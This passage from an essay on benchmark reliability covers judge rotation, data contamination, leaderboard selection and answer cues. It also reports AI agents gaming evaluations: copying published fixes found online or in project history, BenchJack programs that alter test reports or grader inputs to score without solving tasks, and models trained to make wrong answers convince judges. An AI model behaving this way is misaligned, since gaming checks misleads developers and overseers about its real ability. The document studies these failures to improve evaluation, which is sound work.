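*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction for training as well as evaluation. It proves that when peer-prediction scores are the reward, honest and informative answers are the best policy for every model at the training equilibrium, where no model gains by changing its behaviour alone. This is a stronger claim about incentives than GEM's, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium. In the experiments, training with these rewards made deceptive models more accurate. Resistance to deception also increased as the gap in ability between the supervising and supervised models widened, whereas one would expect an ordinary judge to become easier to deceive.

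### Rotating judges

Correcting for judges that are individually strict or lenient takes much less work. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to responses in turn, so that each judge marks an equal share. If five judges' scores for a model differ from the panel's average by 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8 points, those differences cancel out when each judge marks the responses to 16 of 80 questions. This takes 80 judge calls, the same as using one judge, whereas having all five mark every response takes 400.

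The saving can instead pay for more responses. With five calls per question, an evaluator can have five judges mark one response, or generate five responses and have a different judge mark each. Let n be the number of questions, B the number of calls per question and K the number of judges. Leaving out the variation between questions, which is the same for every method, the variance of the average score is

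- (K·σ_R² + σ_E²) / (nB) when all judges mark each response,
- (σ_R² + σ_J² + σ_E²) / (nB) when a random judge marks each response,
- (σ_R² + σ_E²) / (nB) with rotation.

Here σ_R² is the variance between responses to the same question, σ_J² is the variance between judges, and σ_E² is the remaining noise. Rotation is never worse than the other two.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models that also served as the judges. At five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of trials. The disagreement rate was 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each response and 20% with rotation. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, a single judge chose a different winner from the full panel in 20% of trials, and the other three methods never did. Equal numbers of calls cost the same only if the judges have similar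 prices.

Rotation cancels judges' differences from the panel's average, but not errors in the average itself. If every judge prefers long answers, long answers still get higher rotated scores. A judge's preference for models from its own family also stays in the average, though diluted. Rotation also doesn't cancel a judge's reactions to particular questions, such as unusual strictness on poetry, which the formulas treat as noise.

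Rotating the judges on a panel does not fix it once a model has been trained to get wrong answers past them. With rotation, the three judges on Zhou's panel would pass about 80% of the wrong answers after self-play, up from 63% before.

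## Overfitting to fixed answer keys compared

A fixed answer key leaves less room for a judge's taste, but scores on benchmarks that use one can also rise without the model getting better. A model may have seen the questions, or reworded copies of them, in training. Its developer may have tried many versions and kept the one that did best on the public test. Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer. An *agent*, a model that works through tools such as a web browser and a command line, can look up the solution or submit one that passes weak tests without solving the problem.

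### Memorised questions

Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are available. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to get another model to recall the task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each recited the original fix or exact task details for some problems, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

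GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the name from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without remembering anything.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they search the web for benchmark questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks this way and found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. Models tended to score higher on questions that were online. The paper's tool rarely flagged a question wrongly but missed many copies, so the true share may be higher. Finding a question online doesn't prove that any particular model trained on it.

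### GSM1k and the value of new questions

New questions are a more direct test of memorising. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Scale AI had people write to match GSM8K, the primary-school maths problems that Zhou later used for self-play. Because the two sets match, a model that had memorised GSM8K instead of learning the maths should do worse on GSM1k.

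This comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as those in GSM8K. The problem writers matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

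Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The overfitted models could still do much of the maths. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but solved over half of the GSM1k problems.

To check whether memorising explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions, using the average log-probability per character:

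(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where c is the number of characters and the xᵢ are the successive pieces of text. Models that found the old questions more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The exceptions suggest other causes too. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd, found the questions fairly improbable. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which may have passed on information about the solutions.

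GSM1k was useful only temporarily, because its creators promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and any published test can leak into training data.

### Reworded copies

Developers try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, usually by searching for shared runs of words. These filters miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is all public. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, comparing texts by meaning, then had a language model check the closest matches.

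The data contained at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents. All the filters together removed 11% of them and less than 1% of the MBPP equivalents.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, and it rose just as much on the half with no copies in the training data. Smaller doses had an effect too. When each copied question had four equivalents among 10,000 training examples, which is roughly the rate for MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half than models with clean data. (For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because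 the model with clean data got worse.)

New questions of the same type would therefore not have exposed this gain. The researchers suggest also testing the model on a related benchmark, since real skill should carry over. For MuSR they used a set of detective puzzles, and scores stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on these puzzles, so they could hardly have shown an improvement. Training on reworded copies of MBPP did raise accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned some programming.

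### Choosing the best score on a public test

A developer can overfit to a test without training on it, by scoring many versions of a model and keeping the best. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, the best score on a public test of 500 questions will be about 3.3 points too high on average. Real versions tend to miss the same questions, which makes the overestimate smaller.

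Patel and colleagues report a competition for AI agents in which 149 teams could see a public ranking, but a hidden evaluation decided the result. In the planning contest, the 20 ranked teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation than on the public one. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Selection probably explains some of the drop, but the hidden tasks may also have been harder. The public scores were a poor guide to the winner because the 20 teams had only eight different scores among them.

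### Cues in multiple-choice options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 83% | 50% |
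| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

In the first version of TruthfulQA, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out, so the developers cut the options to two in the second version. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, to make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, though, and wrong options written by a model seem to be easier to recognise.

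These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, and an ordinary model may not use all of that information. Without special training, the same Qwen model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues add that answering without the question isn't always a shortcut. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge the question is testing. They therefore also ask the model to guess the missing question, and count the item as flawed only if the model picks the right option but guesses the wrong question.

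### Agents that look up the fix

Agents can find an answer during the test, even if it was never in their training data. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, also uses changes that programmers have already made, so the solution to a public task may be online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, measured this in June 2026. A model read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the agent had found the published fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's stored history of changes.

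Cursor then removed that history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Usual SWE-bench Pro score | With restrictions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | Under 1 |

Retrieval was more common than these drops suggest. The reviewing model classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55% of all tasks, as using a retrieved fix, yet the score fell by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up.

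The restrictions also changed the ranking. On a related multilingual benchmark, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 model settings that Jain lists. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes a benchmark built from private code, but its own model had the largest drop, which makes the finding more credible. Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Its size also depends on the instructions, since agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

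Superconductor found a similar effect in its own ranking of coding agents. The top agent, Grok 4.5 running in Cursor, fell to eighth place once it could no longer reach the solutions through the project history.

### Weak tests and BenchJack

An agent can pass a benchmark's tests without solving the tasks if the tests accept wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, 31% of the passing programs from the company Sakana AI were wrong.

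In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such weaknesses automatically. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to inspect a benchmark's files, list the benchmark's flaws and build a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a model being tested.

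BenchJack listed 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for agents. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its programs got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most of the flaws that made this possible were in the grading set-up. In some benchmarks, the agent works in the same environment as the grader and can change what the grader reads. In others, the grader relies on a test report that the submitted code can alter. Like the null model, these programs show that a system can get a top score without doing the tasks, but they don't show that any ranked model got its score this way.

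Repairs worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. After one round of fixes, the original exploit programs almost always failed, but BenchJack could often build new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, it was below 10% on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues explain that these four already kept the agent well separated from the grader, while the others would need a redesign. A stronger auditor might still find exploits in WebArena and OSWorld that BenchJack did not.

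### How the failures compare

The first six rows of the table concern keyed tests and the last three concern judges.

| What is exploited | What the developer or model must have seen | Does the gain carry over to new questions? | Test that exposes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions or answers | The test itself | No | New questions | Private or regularly replaced questions |
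| Reworded copies | Questions with the same content | Often, if they are the same type | A related benchmark | None proven; filtering by meaning may help |
| Lucky scores on a public test | Public scores for many versions | No | A hidden test set | Ranking by hidden scores |
| Cues in the options | Options written in the same way | Yes, if the cues recur | Options shown without the question | Free-form answers matched to the key |
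| Published solutions | The solution, during the test | Only if the new solution is also within reach | Restricted access; records of the agent's work | Sealed history, restricted internet or private tasks |
| Weak tests or an exposed grader | How the grading works | Yes, under the same grading | Stricter hidden tests; an audit | Better tests, and a grader the agent can't alter |
| A style the judge likes | The judge's verdicts or a related model's text | Yes | Unrelated judges; the same content in another style | Style control or a mixed panel, both partial |
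| Convincing wrong answers | The judge's verdicts | Yes | A held-out check | Held-out checks; commit-first judging if the judge can do the task |
| Text that confuses the judge | The judge's form and its verdicts on other prompts | Yes | A person reading the outputs | Retraining the judge, which may not stop new attacks |

The main difference appears on new questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random half of them. It scores 80% on the old test and 60% on a new one of equal difficulty. The 20-point gap shows that something is wrong.

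If the same model is graded by a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, it scores 73%. If the model then learns to make its wrong answers more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them, the score rises to 81%. The score is still 81% on new questions of equal difficulty, because the model has learned what convinces the judge. Secret or renewed prompts therefore can't expose this gain.

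Experiments with judges support this. The null model, Zhou's self-play model and the students that benefited from preference leakage all got inflated scores on prompts that neither the search nor the training had used.

Exposing such a gain requires a different judge or a held-out check. A different judge is the weaker option because it may make the same mistakes. Most of the other models also accepted the wrong answers that Zhou's Qwen3-4B accepted, and human judges may also favor lists or long answers. A held-out check that doesn't depend on how an answer reads avoids this problem, but it only works when there is something to check.

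Tests with fixed answer keys can also be gamed in ways that new questions don't fix. Memorising answers helps only on the questions memorised, but cues in the options and weaknesses in the grading can raise scores on every question made the same way. If a benchmark's grader accepts altered test reports, a model that alters them would still score 100% after 500 new tasks were added. These faults are usually in a file that someone can inspect and correct, whereas a judge's preference for confident prose can't be corrected by editing one line.

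### Wrong keys and narrow keys

A test suite, like a judge, has a true-positive and a false-positive rate. In its February audit, OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. Most of the flaws were in tests that required details the task didn't specify, such as a function name, or checked for features that weren't in the task description. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks still make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

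Tests that are too narrow also increase the advantage of memorising. A good programmer cannot guess that the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", but a model trained on the release notes may have memorised the name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. In 9.4% of tasks, the engineers judged the most common problem to be tests that let incomplete fixes through. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing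 company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the project history.

Held-out tests can be faulty in the same ways, and Gozel shows how to check them. A useful held-out test must catch at least one wrong program that passes every visible test, and 12 of Gozel's 13 did. Gozel also ran 16 deliberately broken programs through the tests and compared each test with the task's description. One broken program passed, and two tests checked for things the description didn't require. In the first run, removing those two tests lowered the average correctness of programs written for the interval task from 0.68 to 0.52, because most wrong programs had passed them.

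### Keys that need a model

Many benchmarks with answer keys now also use a language model for grading, because a free-form answer can be right without matching the key's wording. Chandak and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 as a grader on hard competition maths problems whose answers a program could check. When the prompt included the correct answer, the model only had to decide whether the response matched it, and its chance-corrected agreement with the program was 0.98. Without the key, agreement was 0.72. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.97 with the key, so providing the key can improve agreement more than using a much larger grader. Multiple choice had the lowest agreement, 0.26, mostly because it credited the tested model with answers it couldn't produce without seeing the options.

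Matching an answer against a reference can still fail. Zhao and colleagues found that older judges accepted a bare colon even when given the correct answer. A post on Kang's site, also titled *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reports that a model that grades some WebArena tasks made mistakes as simple as missing that 45 + 8 is not 63. Matching also needs a question with one specific answer. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, there are endless correct drawings, and checking for a loop is easier than comparing the drawing with a reference.

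Model judges can also help protect tests with fixed answer keys. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which it was easy to cheat, for instance by writing the expected results into the program. A model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Cursor also relied on a model to count retrieved fixes. Such a judge looks for evidence of a specific act, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is good.

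### Safety and coverage

The argument for keyed tests is that their failures are easier to prove and repair. OpenAI could list the broken tasks, and Cursor could block two ways of getting the answer and measure the effect. Essay benchmarks have no equivalent procedure, and critics and defenders of a judge may both be appealing to taste.

Most of what people ask language models for has no answer key. If benchmarks relied only on answer keys, advice, explanations, stories and long reports would go unmeasured, and developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure. *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, a 2025 blog post, makes this complaint about abilities that are hard to measure. It also suggests that realistic tests such as SWE-bench predict usefulness better than multiple choice but are probably easier to game. Evidence from 2026 supports the point about gaming,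 since the internet access that makes a coding test realistic also lets an agent find the answer.

The safety argument holds for claims about the skill a key covers, but it doesn't justify using a maths score to measure writing. Similarly, MMLU couldn't show whether training on Arena data had improved a model's open-ended answers. OpenAI's response to contaminated coding tests is partly to move away from answer keys. It recommends tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade as a whole, as in its GDPval benchmark, even though this costs far more.

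The two kinds of test can also be combined. Patel and colleagues argue that a leaderboard needs some component that doesn't depend on a judge, because otherwise no one could tell if the judge's standards had shifted. They cite Gaia2, an agent benchmark whose fixed checks compare an agent's actions with a sequence that people have approved. Of the runs those checks accepted, 99% were correct, and they accepted 95% of the correct runs. An essay benchmark could include some questions with known answers to test whether its judge had become easier to fool on facts, but these wouldn't show whether the judge overrates ornate prose.
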